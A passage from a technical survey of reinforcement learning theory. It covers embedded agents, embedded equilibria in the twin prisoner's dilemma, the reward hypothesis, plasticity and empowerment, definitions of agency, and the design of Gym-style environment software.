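An embedded agent is also too small to hold an exact model of its world, but it can still learn. Dong and colleagues, who devised the service station example, proved a guarantee for a version of Q-learning in arbitrarily complex environments. The time the agent needs to learn depends on how many states it keeps track of and how long it takes to evaluate the best policy it can represent, but not on the complexity of the environment. The agent may have a permanent loss in performance, which is at most proportional to how badly its states distort the values of its actions.

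The *big world hypothesis* holds that the world is so much bigger than any agent that the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on one policy. Researchers usually study it by limiting an agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the fact that the environment contains the agent.

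They define a *universal-local environment* as one that is universal, meaning it can simulate any algorithm, and local, meaning the same rule applies everywhere and each part's next state depends only on that part and a finite neighbourhood. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell two steps ahead requires knowing the 24 cells around it.

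An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells. Some cells hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal state, and the agent computes by the same rule that governs the whole grid. If the agent's input includes everything outside that can affect its internal state, then from the agent's point of view the rest of the grid is a POMDP with infinitely many states.

No patch, however large, can produce every possible behaviour. Ten internal cells have $2^{10} = 1024$ states, so if the input doesn't change, the agent must start to repeat itself within 1,024 steps. A bigger patch can take longer to repeat, but it still has a finite number of states.

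Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such agents, which they call *interactivity*. Let $b$ be the agent's sequence of inputs and outputs, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence. Interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1}),$$

the amount by which knowing the past shortens the description of the future. It is low for an agent that always picks Left, whose future is simple anyway, and for one that tosses coins, whose past doesn't help to predict its future. The maximum depends on the agent's capacity.

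No program can compute $K$ in general, so their learning algorithm instead compares the prediction errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a copy that has stopped. They prove that finite capacity limits how well an agent can do by this measure, and that the agent does worse if it stops learning.

This result depends heavily on the goal. A predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy, so it scores zero by definition, whatever the world's size. With ordinary rewards, the best policy may be very simple. At the service station, for example, an agent that always uses fast service earns the maximum reward and has nothing more to learn.

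In the experiment, agents saw only their own actions and had to keep producing behaviour that was new but learnable. Agents whose policy was a standard nonlinear neural network soon failed. Agents with a deep linear network, which has many layers but can compute only linear functions, kept going by producing slowly changing waves. Extra layers helped these agents a lot, and wider layers helped a little. This is a demanding test for learning algorithms, but it involved no outside world, so it isn't evidence about how big the world is.

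### Memory outside the agent

A big world can also help a small agent by storing information for it. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. For example, if a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place, seeing the folded page later guarantees that she saw it unfolded before. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without making the history less informative about the next observation.

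In their terms, an agent *externalizes memory* if it would need more internal capacity to do equally well without the artifacts. They tested this on a 13-by-13 grid, where an agent had to find an unknown goal and saw only a noisy image of the nine cells around it. The agents used Q-learning with 16 to 576 adjustable weights per action, and each test had 30 runs.

When the image showed the shortest path to the goal, an agent with 16 weights earned more than an agent with 64 weights and no path. Without the path, agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. The agents weren't simply following a trail to the goal, because paths that wandered at random or veered away from it also helped in some tests, as did a set of geometric landmarks. An agent with 256 weights and either a random path or the landmarks beat an agent with 400 weights that had neither.

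But the experimenters drew those paths, so the paths did not record anything the agents had done. A landmark may help just by making places easier to tell apart. The best experiment for testing memory had each agent leave its own trail, which slowly faded. In that experiment, total reward rose at nearly every capacity, but the test for externalized memory was statistically significant at only one, 256 weights.

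Martin and colleagues point out that nobody rewarded the agents for leaving or reading a trail. If these results hold more widely, measuring an agent's memory capacity requires looking beyond the boundary the modeller drew.

### Predicting one's own actions

The most direct way to embed a universal Bayesian agent such as AIXI is to give it programs that generate its actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI* and show that it can fail to learn a very simple environment, one that copies the agent's action, 0 or 1, and returns it as the reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on a reward that matches the action.

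This happens because programs gain weight by predicting the actions well, even if they predict the rewards badly. Ordinary AIXI weights a program only by how well it predicts observations, so the copying environment does not lose weight for failing to predict the agent's actions.

A small change fixes this failure for deterministic environments. If the agent rescales the mixture's probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns every such environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether something similar holds for random environments is an open problem. The failure also requires an adversary to choose the actions. Joint AIXI may never choose such actions itself, so nobody knows whether it would do badly in practice.

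Meulemans and colleagues also have their agents predict actions and observations together, but they require that the agent's own behaviour be among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a *universe* $\lambda$, which gives a probability to every history, including the agent's part of it. The agent averages over universes to get a mixture $\rho$. It updates the weight of each universe twice per step, once after its own action $a$ and once after the observation $o$:

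$$w(\lambda\mid h\,a) = w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}, \qquad w(\lambda\mid h\,a\,o) = w(\lambda\mid h\,a)\,\frac{\lambda(o\mid h,a)}{\rho(o\mid h,a)}.$$

A decoupled agent makes only the second kind of update. The embedded agent then follows an *embedded best response*, the policy that earns the most if observations follow $\rho(o\mid h,a)$. It needs a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that $\rho$ gives every history a positive probability. This prevents the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, though it doesn't guarantee sensible expectations about actions the agent never takes.

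### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A decoupled agent assigns the same probability $p$ to its twin cooperating, whatever the agent itself does. Cooperating earns $2p$ on average and defecting earns $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Defecting is always better by 1, so both twins defect and get 1 each.

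An embedded agent treats its own action as evidence about its twin. If it is certain that the twin is an exact copy, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Suppose instead that it gives probability $c$ to the twin being a copy, and otherwise expects an independent player who cooperates with probability $x$. Then

$$\text{cooperating: } 2\big(c + (1-c)x\big), \qquad\qquad \text{defecting: } 1 + 2(1-c)x.$$

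The difference is $2c - 1$, so the agent cooperates if it is more than 50% sure that the other player is a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues let two such agents find this out by playing repeatedly. The agents care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation plays no part. They start with the same prior probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy. Because they really are copies, they always make the same move, and every matching move is further evidence. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy defects in the first $k$ rounds against an opponent who also defects. Two copies would both do this with probability $m_k$, and two independent players with probability $m_k^2$. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, Bayes' rule therefore gives

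$$c_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2. Under the prior, 10% of policies always defect, and in each round, half of the others that are still defecting stop. The values of $m_k$ are then 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, and $c_k$ rises from 20% to 31%, 43% and 54%. The twins defect for three rounds and cooperate forever after. But if $\alpha$ is 0.05, $c_k$ stays below 35% and they defect forever, because policies that always defect fit the history too well for $c_k$ to rise further.

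The outcome depends on the prior, so Meulemans and colleagues argue from simplicity that $\alpha$ should be large. A universe with two copies of one program takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different programs of similar complexity. This is a reason to expect copies in general, though an agent playing against a stranger may have better evidence to go on.

### Embedded equilibria

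In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own mixture, and the agent's predictions about the course of play are correct. In the $\varepsilon$-version, the predicted and true distributions over histories differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance.

The exact version needs a rule for actions that have probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues take the limit of beliefs that give these actions a small probability. Suppose an agent believes that both twins cooperate with probability $1-\epsilon$ and both defect with probability $\epsilon$. Given that it defects, it is certain that its twin defects too. This remains true as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

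But another sequence of beliefs could assign the probability $\epsilon$ to the agent defecting alone. Defecting would then appear to earn 3, and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. Once the twins have settled on cooperation, they never defect, so they never observe evidence that favours one sequence over the other.

An *embedded equilibrium* removes some of this freedom. All agents share a probability distribution over possible universes, perhaps because they run the same code. If an agent considers an action it never takes, it uses this distribution to predict how the others would act. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the others' policies would stay the same. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium but never a Nash equilibrium.

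The main convergence theorem concerns agents that play a game repeatedly forever, see all past actions and know their own payoffs. Each agent plays an embedded best response to a mixture with a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth, and the grain of truth must cover the agent's own policy too. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the agents are playing an $\varepsilon$-subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all have the same mixture, their play also comes close to that of an $\varepsilon$-embedded equilibrium. If their beliefs treat their own policies and the environment as independent, the theorem reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's result for ordinary Bayesian players.

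The theorem is much less informative in general environments, where agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs, and the same is true of the corresponding equilibrium for decoupled agents. Such agents never test their belief that other actions would turn out badly, like the players in the matching game who never left their routines.

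### What the Reflective Universal Inductor adds

A grain of truth is harder to obtain here than for a decoupled agent, because the true universe includes the agent's own policy. That policy depends on the agent's prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe the agent has to predict. The twins still have a grain of truth, because "defect for three rounds, then cooperate" is on their list of policies.

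Meulemans and colleagues offer two solutions for a list that contains all computable universes. One extends reflective oracles to embedded agents, but the oracle's arbitrary answers about programs that never produce an output affect the mixture.

The other, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, is new. It is a universal mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions, for example whether the next bit will be 1 with probability greater than $p$. Programs that produce no output add nothing to the mixture. An agent that uses the inductor can therefore share a universe with other agents that use it, and they can all predict each other and themselves.

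Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists, but all agents that use it must share the same prior, whereas agents with a reflective oracle may have different ones. The agents can also query the inductor only a limited number of times per action, so they plan a fixed number of steps ahead rather than infinitely far, and use predictions of their own behaviour to estimate what comes later.

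### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that the cooperating twins are making a mistake, because neither twin's choice affects the other's. If a fault made one twin defect while the other cooperated, the defector would earn 3 instead of 2. The embedded agent expects only 1 from defecting because it treats its choice as evidence of what its twin will do.

An agent that reasons causally can still have hypotheses about copies of itself, but it would update its beliefs about the universe on its observations and not on the action it is considering, so it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues built their agents to reason evidentially instead, because this makes new kinds of cooperation possible and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed's thought experiments,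 in which causal reasoning leads to inconsistent choices over time.

The first two reasons don't answer the objection. Causal theorists already accept that twins who cooperate end up richer, as people who take one box do in Newcomb's problem. And the fact that a model estimates conditional probabilities doesn't show that an agent should choose by them. Ahmed's cases are more relevant, because they would count against causal reasoning even for someone who doesn't care about cooperation.

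Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, averaged over the agent's prior, taking similarities between agents into account never makes predictions worse. A causal theorist can accept this result, because both sides predict that the twins will make the same move. They disagree only about whether that prediction is a reason to cooperate.

The agents' behaviour can't settle the question either. In another example, a decoupled agent believes that its environment may copy whatever it does. It ends up cooperating with its twin under the same condition on the prior as the embedded agent, but because it falsely believes that its choice causes the twin's.

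## Defining agents and environments by the same mathematics

An embedded agent is part of its environment, but even theories that separate the two may barely distinguish them. Abel and colleagues observed in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* that swapping actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

The biased coin in the matching game, for example, is an environment that outputs Left 70% of the time. If we call its outputs actions, it is an agent with a fixed policy, and its environment is the player who tries to match it. When Alice and Bob play poker, each player's actions are the other's observations, so each is the other's environment.

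The symmetry depends on requiring the same minimum number of actions and observations. The plasticity paper requires at least two of each. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, requires at least two actions but only one observation, so it allows an environment that can send only one observation but not an agent that can take only one action.

If an agent and its environment are the same kind of function, something else must distinguish the agent. It could be the rules it follows, its learning or its objectives.

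### Who moves first, and who may randomise

Authors differ on whether the agent or the environment goes first. In Hutter's 2004 book on universal AI, the agent acts first. The plasticity paper uses the same order and describes it as a harmless convenience. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* instead gives the agent an observation first.

An early version of *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines whether the order really is harmless. Suppose a laboratory builds agents for one framework, and a factory wants to use them in another. The laboratory needs a way to convert each agent $\pi$ into an agent $\pi^*$ that can run in the factory's environments. It also needs a counterpart $\mu_*$ of each factory environment $\mu$ in which the original agents can run. The conversion is faithful if it preserves every comparison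 between two agents:

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\mu} < V^{\rho^*}_{\mu} \iff V^{\pi}_{\mu_*} < V^{\rho}_{\mu_*},$$

where $V$ is the expected total reward. If the frameworks differ only in that the factory's rewards are always even numbers, for example, the laboratory can simply have each agent halve the rewards it receives.

Agents that expect an observation first are easy to convert into agents that act first. They simply act as if they had already seen some fixed observation. This conversion is also *strong*, meaning that if two environments rank some pair of agents differently, the counterparts of those environments also rank some pair differently.

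The opposite conversion is harder. An agent that expects to act first could assume that it has already picked Left, but this makes some different agents identical. Suppose one agent always picks Left, another always picks Right, and a third tosses a coin for its first action and then repeats the result forever. If the third agent assumes that it has already picked Left, it always picks Left from then on, so it earns the same as the first agent in any counterpart environment. In the original framework, though, it earns the average of what the other two earn, which differs from what the first agent earns unless the first two agents earn the same.

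One faithful conversion makes the agent respond to the previous observation instead of the latest one. However capable the original agent was, the converted one would do badly with a drill instructor who rewards immediate obedience. Another conversion ignores the first observation, but that observation might contain the key to an encrypted message. The paper proves that this second conversion can't be strong. It leaves open whether the first one is, and whether any strong conversion exists in this direction. This problem is less serious for a designer, because an agent written for the right order doesn't have to discard anything.

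In a later version of the paper, Alexander and Pedersen consider which side may randomise. Agents can be deterministic or random, and so can environments, which gives four frameworks and twelve possible conversions between them. When all rewards are integers, they find that five of these exist. Agents from the framework with deterministic agents and random environments can be converted to any of the other three, and agents from any framework can be converted to the one with random agents and deterministic environments. These conversions are easy because a deterministic agent is a special case of a random one, and likewise for environments.

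Some of the other conversions are impossible. Suppose we could convert random agents into deterministic ones for deterministic environments, and two of the converted agents scored 3 and 7 in some environment. We could mix the two original agents with any probabilities, so infinitely many mixtures would have different scores between those of the originals. Their converted versions would then need infinitely many different scores between 3 and 7, which is impossible because every score is an integer when rewards are integers and there is no randomness.

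This argument rules out four conversions. Alexander and Pedersen's proof for the other three has a gap. It compares one agent's scores in two environments, but their definition restricts only comparisons between two agents in the same environment. The definition permits a trivial conversion in these three cases, which turns every agent into one of two fixed agents, depending on its first action. The counterpart of each environment gives a reward of 1 for a first action that selects the better of the two. The early version has a stricter definition that excludes this conversion, and it proves the main negative result differently.

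Neither version identifies a rule that only an agent can follow. Allowing randomness does have opposite effects on agents and environments, but this is because the definition uses environments to compare agents by their rewards. If environments had rewards too, one could use agents to compare environments in the same way.

### What counts as learning

Learning doesn't settle the matter either. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes it as switching between simpler policies, which form a *basis*. A *learning rule* $\sigma$ chooses the policy to follow after each history:

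$$\pi(a \mid h) = [\sigma(h)](a \mid h).$$

Abel and colleagues call an agent a *continual learner* if there is no possible history after which it behaves like a single member of the basis forever. A reinforcement learning problem is *continual* if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

By symmetry, the definition also applies to environments. In the matching game, suppose the opponent plays the opposite of the agent's most frequent past choice, and Left in a tie. Let the basis consist of "always Left" and "always Right". If the agent alternates, the opponent does too, so it is a continual learner. If the agent always picks Left, the opponent switches to Right after the first round and then stops learning. If we add the opponent's counting rule to the basis, the opponent is not a continual learner, whatever the agent does.

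Abel and colleagues prove that this dependence on the basis is almost unavoidable. Under a mild condition, every continual problem stops being continual with some other choice of basis. But they argue that the basis isn't arbitrary in practice. For a neural network, it can be the set of policies that the network's weights can represent, and the learning rule is the algorithm that adjusts them. This is a good answer for a program whose design is known, but it is less helpful for the rival boat owner, whose behaviour the agent can describe in many ways.

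An experiment by Abel and colleagues shows why continual learning can matter. The environment contained ten MDPs and switched to another with probability 0.001 at each step, with no signal to the agent. Over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size received more reward than Q-learning whose step size shrank to zero. Abel and colleagues call this result unsurprising. The fishing agent with its empty lake had the same problem as the learner whose step size shrank.

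An agent may also stop learning without settling on a single action. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, consider agents with finitely many internal states. A fixed rule $u(s,a,o)$ gives the next internal state, and a fixed policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the action probabilities. The internal state contains everything about the agent that can change, including its memory and its weights. They then define two kinds of convergence:

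- Behaviour has converged when the *minimal size* stops falling. This is the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce everything the agent might still do.
- Performance has converged when the *distortion* stops falling. This is the largest difference in expected future performance between two occasions on which the agent is in the same internal state.

Neither an agent's minimal size nor its distortion can rise over time. An agent that settles on one arm of a bandit has a minimal size of 1. One that alternates between Left and Right forever has a minimal size of 2, so its behaviour has converged even though its actions keep changing. In an MDP, an agent that settles on a fixed policy ends up with a distortion of zero, but a Q-learner with too few internal states to tell situations apart can keep a positive distortion forever. Minimal size and distortion can also converge at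 different times.

The classical convergence guarantee for Q-learning is hard to apply under these definitions. It requires step sizes that keep shrinking, and an agent with finitely many internal states can't store infinitely many step sizes. Abel and colleagues leave open whether any bounded version of Q-learning converges in the original sense.

Minimal size can also be defined for environments. The biased coin has size 1, while the opponent who counts has no finite size, because one choice's lead over the other can grow without limit. Distortion is harder to apply to environments because it measures performance, and an environment usually has no reward of its own.

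### The reward hypothesis

Both of these 2023 papers assume that a reward function can express all of an agent's goals. This is the *reward hypothesis*, which Sutton formulated. Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out when it holds in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). They start from a person's preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over histories, and require five axioms:

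- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal indifference*: delaying either of two futures by the same step reduces their importance by the same factor $\gamma$.

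The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which imply that the person maximises the expected value of some utility $u$. The fifth makes that utility a sum of discounted rewards. If $t$ is a single step, meaning an action and an observation, and $tA$ is that step followed by the future $A$, it requires indifference between two gambles:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,(tA) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma}\,(tB) + \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,A.$$

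Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward $r$ such that $u(tA) = r(t) + \gamma\,u(A)$, where $\gamma$ may depend on the step. One direction is easy to check, because with this utility both gambles have the value $\big(r(t) + \gamma u(A) + \gamma u(B)\big)/(1+\gamma)$.

Some reasonable goals violate the axioms. Suppose a boat owner wants the largest average catch with at most a 1% risk of sinking. Plan A brings in 10 fish with a 2% risk, plan B brings in 5 with no risk, and plan C is to stay in the harbour. The owner prefers B to A because A is too dangerous. But a coin toss between A and C has a 1% risk and an average catch of 5, while a toss between B and C has an average catch of 2.5. The owner therefore prefers the toss that includes A, which violates independence, so no reward function can express this goal exactly.

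Modellers do not require an environment to satisfy such axioms. It can be any function from histories to observations, whether or not its behaviour fits a consistent set of preferences. This is the clearest difference so far between agents and environments, but it lies in what modellers assume, and an observer could not find it in the functions themselves.

We can't tell whether an environment has goals by looking for a reward that it maximises, because there always is one. Every policy maximises a reward that is always zero. A deterministic environment also maximises a reward that is 1 when it produces the observation its own rule prescribes, and 0 otherwise. A useful test of whether something has goals therefore has to rule out goals that the observer made up to fit its behaviour.

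### Plasticity and empowerment

One can measure how much an agent and its environment influence each other instead of asking about goals. An agent's *empowerment* is how much it influences what it will observe, and its *plasticity* is how much its observations influence what it does. Earlier researchers had defined empowerment, and the plasticity paper adds a matching definition of plasticity.

Both use *mutual information*, $I(X;Y)$, the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Mutual information has no direction. It is the same whether an agent controls a light or merely copies it. *Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, counts only influence from earlier symbols on later ones. If the agent acts first in each of $n$ rounds, the two directions are

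$$I(A \to O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}), \qquad I(O \to A) = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}),$$

where $A_{1:i}$ stands for the first $i$ actions. The first sum is the agent's empowerment and the second its plasticity. According to a *conservation law*, they add up to the total mutual information:

$$I(A_{1:n};\, O_{1:n}) = I(A \to O) + I(O \to A).$$

Abel and colleagues extend the definitions and the law to any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations, so they can measure an agent's plasticity at different times in its life.

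Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and, as its first action, sends the result, 0 or 1, through a channel that flips it with probability $\epsilon$. The agent observes the output and repeats it as its second action. Let $H(\epsilon) = -\epsilon\log_2\epsilon - (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$. The agent's empowerment is the information its first action gives about the observation, which is $1 - H(\epsilon)$ bits. Its plasticity is the information the observation adds to a prediction of the second action from the first, which is $H(\epsilon)$ bits.

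| Probability of a flip | Empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.11 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The observation carries one bit in every case. If the channel never flips the bit, the agent already knows what it will see. If the channel flips it half the time, the agent has no control over the observation, and the whole bit is new information to the agent.

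This is a case of the paper's *tension theorem*. Over the same stretch of $n_A$ actions and $n_O$ observations, empowerment and plasticity together can't exceed

$$\min\{\,n_A \log_2|A|,\; n_O \log_2|O|\,\},$$

where $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The paper's printed formula counts each stretch as one step shorter, which would wrongly give a limit of 0 for the example. With two actions and one observation, the correct limit is 1 bit, and the agent reaches it at every value of $\epsilon$.

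Abel and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end the lever fully controls the light, and at the other it does nothing. A mouse that stays where it has full control can never learn how the lights behave on their own. But the theorem limits the two quantities only when they are measured over the same period, so the mouse could explore at one end and later use its control at the other.

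Swapping the names of actions and observations also swaps plasticity and empowerment. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In poker, for example, having more chips lets Alice make more possible bets, which gives her more ways to influence Bob and makes Bob more open to influence.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, under this measure of plasticity, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity. A Q-learner that finds its way through a maze with fixed walls has clearly learned something, but its past actions already determine everything it has seen, so its observations add no information. One remedy, if the agent's memory is limited, is to measure how observations affect its memory or beliefs. Another is to treat a random choice of maze as part of the environment, which is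 then no longer deterministic, so the agent can have positive plasticity.

### Is a thermostat an agent?

Abel and colleagues suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. But the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so the environment of any agent also meets this definition.

A thermostat that turns the heater on below 20 degrees and off otherwise shows another difficulty. The weather varies, so the thermostat's observations affect its actions in ways its past actions don't reveal, and its plasticity is positive. But its rule is deterministic, so anyone who knows the past temperatures also knows what the thermostat did, and its actions add nothing to a prediction of the next temperature. Its empowerment is therefore zero, even though it heats the room. A faulty thermostat that sometimes sticks at random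 would have positive empowerment and pass the test. The working thermostat passes only if we use the original definition of empowerment, which takes the maximum over all the policies that could control the heater, and so measures what the heater makes possible rather than what this thermostat does.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* chooses outputs that serve a goal. Each explanation has a prior probability, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent. If shorter descriptions have higher priors, a goal made up to fit the behaviour does little to make the agent explanation more probable, because describing the goal takes as long as describing the behaviour.

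Suppose the thermostat's short rule takes 10 bits to describe, a goal that leads to the same behaviour takes 20, and devices and agents are otherwise equally likely. The odds are then $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1, that the thermostat is a device. A chess program could instead be more likely to be an agent, because "win the game" is much shorter than a list of replies to every position. The odds depend on the language used for the descriptions and on how much the observer already knows about the system's surroundings.

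*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses experiments instead. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it to switch the heater on when the room is hot, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

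This test can distinguish the two sides of an interface because one side may adapt when the other doesn't. The room's physics stays the same whatever the thermostat's designers do. In the matching game, the coin would behave the same if the payoffs changed, while the partner who wants a match would respond. But the observer has to change how actions affect the world, or know what would happen if someone did, so records of past behaviour may not be enough.

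*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by David Abel and colleagues, argues that no test can avoid such choices. It considers four properties that philosophers and biologists have proposed as essential to agency, and finds that each depends on a *reference frame* that the observer has to supply:

- An agent is an individual, separate from its surroundings. But someone has to draw the boundary, around the thermostat alone or around the thermostat, the heater and the wiring.
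- An agent is the source of its actions. Whether the thermostat or its designer switches on the heater depends on which causes the observer includes.
- An agent has goals. Since every system maximises some reward, the observer has to decide which goals count.
- An agent adapts. Whether a change in behaviour is adaptation or part of one fixed rule depends on the choice of basis.

Cartesian frames make the first of these choices explicit, and Sutton and Barto make it by drawing the boundary where the agent's control ends.

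Comparing agency to speed offers a reply to critics who might call this view of agency subjective. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two observers who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. The comparison is only partial, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while no comparable rule converts the result of *Agents and Devices* into that of *Discovering Agents*. Still, the argument explains why the tests can give different results for the thermostat even if none of them misdescribes how it works.

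### The environment spotlight

It is odd that the field has studied environments so much more than agents, given how similar the two are mathematically. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* describes this as a modelling imbalance. The usual diagram has one box for the agent and one for the environment, but researchers begin by fully specifying the MDP, then study what happens when its rewards, transitions or states have special structure. Abel and colleagues consider this a poor way to understand agents, partly because a real agent never sees the environment's state, and partly because the standard models leave out the agent's limited memory and computing power.

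Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan develop the complaint in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The first dogma is the imbalance, which they call the *environment spotlight*. The second is that learning means finding a solution to a task rather than adapting endlessly, and the third is the reward hypothesis. They recommend giving up the first two and treating the third with more care, since Bowling and colleagues' axioms specify which goals it covers.

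A defender of the usual practice could point out that most of the field's algorithms are themselves descriptions of agents, and that the papers on opponent shaping and nested beliefs model other agents in great detail. They could add that it is hard to judge an agent without specifying an environment. Even an agent's minimal size and distortion depend on its environment, and an agent that settles in one environment may never settle in another.

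Assumptions about the environment also make strong results possible. Watkins and Dayan could prove that Q-learning converges because they assumed that the environment's laws are fixed. Much less can be proved when the environment can be any function of the history. Abel and colleagues show in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent ever settles on a member of a given basis.

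These replies justify studying environments, but they don't justify neglecting agents. Dong and colleagues could prove their guarantee for Q-learning in arbitrarily complex environments only because they described the agent's internal states as carefully as others describe an MDP.

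## How training software defines an environment

In practice, researchers write an environment as a program or download one, and the program's commands contain assumptions of their own. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) introduced the toolkit whose design others followed. It gives every environment the same few commands but includes no standard agent, so that users can write agents in any style. The software therefore also focuses on the environment rather than the agent.

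### Reset and step

A Gym environment has two main commands. `reset` puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation. `step` carries out an action and returns the next observation, a reward, and a signal for whether the episode is over. A program for the fishing boat would call `reset` once, then call `step` for each day of the season with "fish" or "move" as the action.

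Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, present Gym's successor and translate these commands into the terms of a POMDP. If $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, then

$$\text{reset: } s \sim \mu,\;\; o \sim O(s), \qquad\qquad \text{step}(a)\text{: } s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a),\;\; o \sim O(s'),\;\; r = R(s,a,s').$$

The agent and the environment take turns, and only `step` moves the environment forward. The fish wait while the agent chooses, which they wouldn't do in a real lake. Software with several parts can break this rule. *EnvHarness* (2026) has a separate command for looking at the environment again, because another component may change it after `reset` but before the agent acts.

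The environment returns the reward with the observation, so whoever writes the environment usually writes the objective too. Gymnasium also offers a format in which the transitions and the reward are separate functions. A researcher could then reward the boat for saving fuel without changing the rules of the lakes.

Gym also assumes that an episode can restart, so a sunken boat is afloat after the next `reset`. Returning to the middle of an episode is harder. *EnvHarness* can save the full state of a simple environment, but copying a web browser or a game engine takes too many resources, so it can return these only to the start of an episode.

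Gym used one signal for two kinds of ending, and Gymnasium separates them. An episode *terminates* when the agent reaches a final state, such as a win or a crash. It is *truncated* when the researcher's time limit stops it first. Suppose the boat earns 2 a day fishing in the east, where staying forever is worth 20 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the program stops after 100 days. A learner that treats the stop as truncation values the last day at $2 + 0.9 \times 20 = 20$, the same as every other day, while one that treats it as termination values the last day at 2. If the agent can't see the date, the last day looks like any other, so treating the stop as termination gives conflicting values for the same situation.

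Finally, `step` receives only an action, so a predictor that reads the agent's probabilities, like the one in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, needs some other access to the agent. An ordinary opponent needs no such access. In Gym's first version of Go, the program Pachi played the other side from inside the environment. Pachi was designed to win, but the agent received its moves only as part of what `step` returned.

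### Several agents in one program

Many tools for training several agents extend `step` so that it takes everyone's actions at once, as in a Markov game. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) argues that this misrepresents how the programs run, because they usually process the actions one at a time. Suppose Alice and Bob both try to enter the same square, and the program handles Alice first because her name comes first in a list. By the time it gets to Bob, the observation he acted on is out of date. Players trained this way learn the effects of the list's order as well as the game.

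Another problem arose in a popular game where eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders, which move at random. The program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and then checked for captures, so an evader could escape after the pursuers had surrounded it. Swapping two lines of code raised the expected reward of learned policies by up to 22%. Terry and colleagues attribute this to removing random noise from the reward, but the new order also makes captures easier, which may explain part of the gain.

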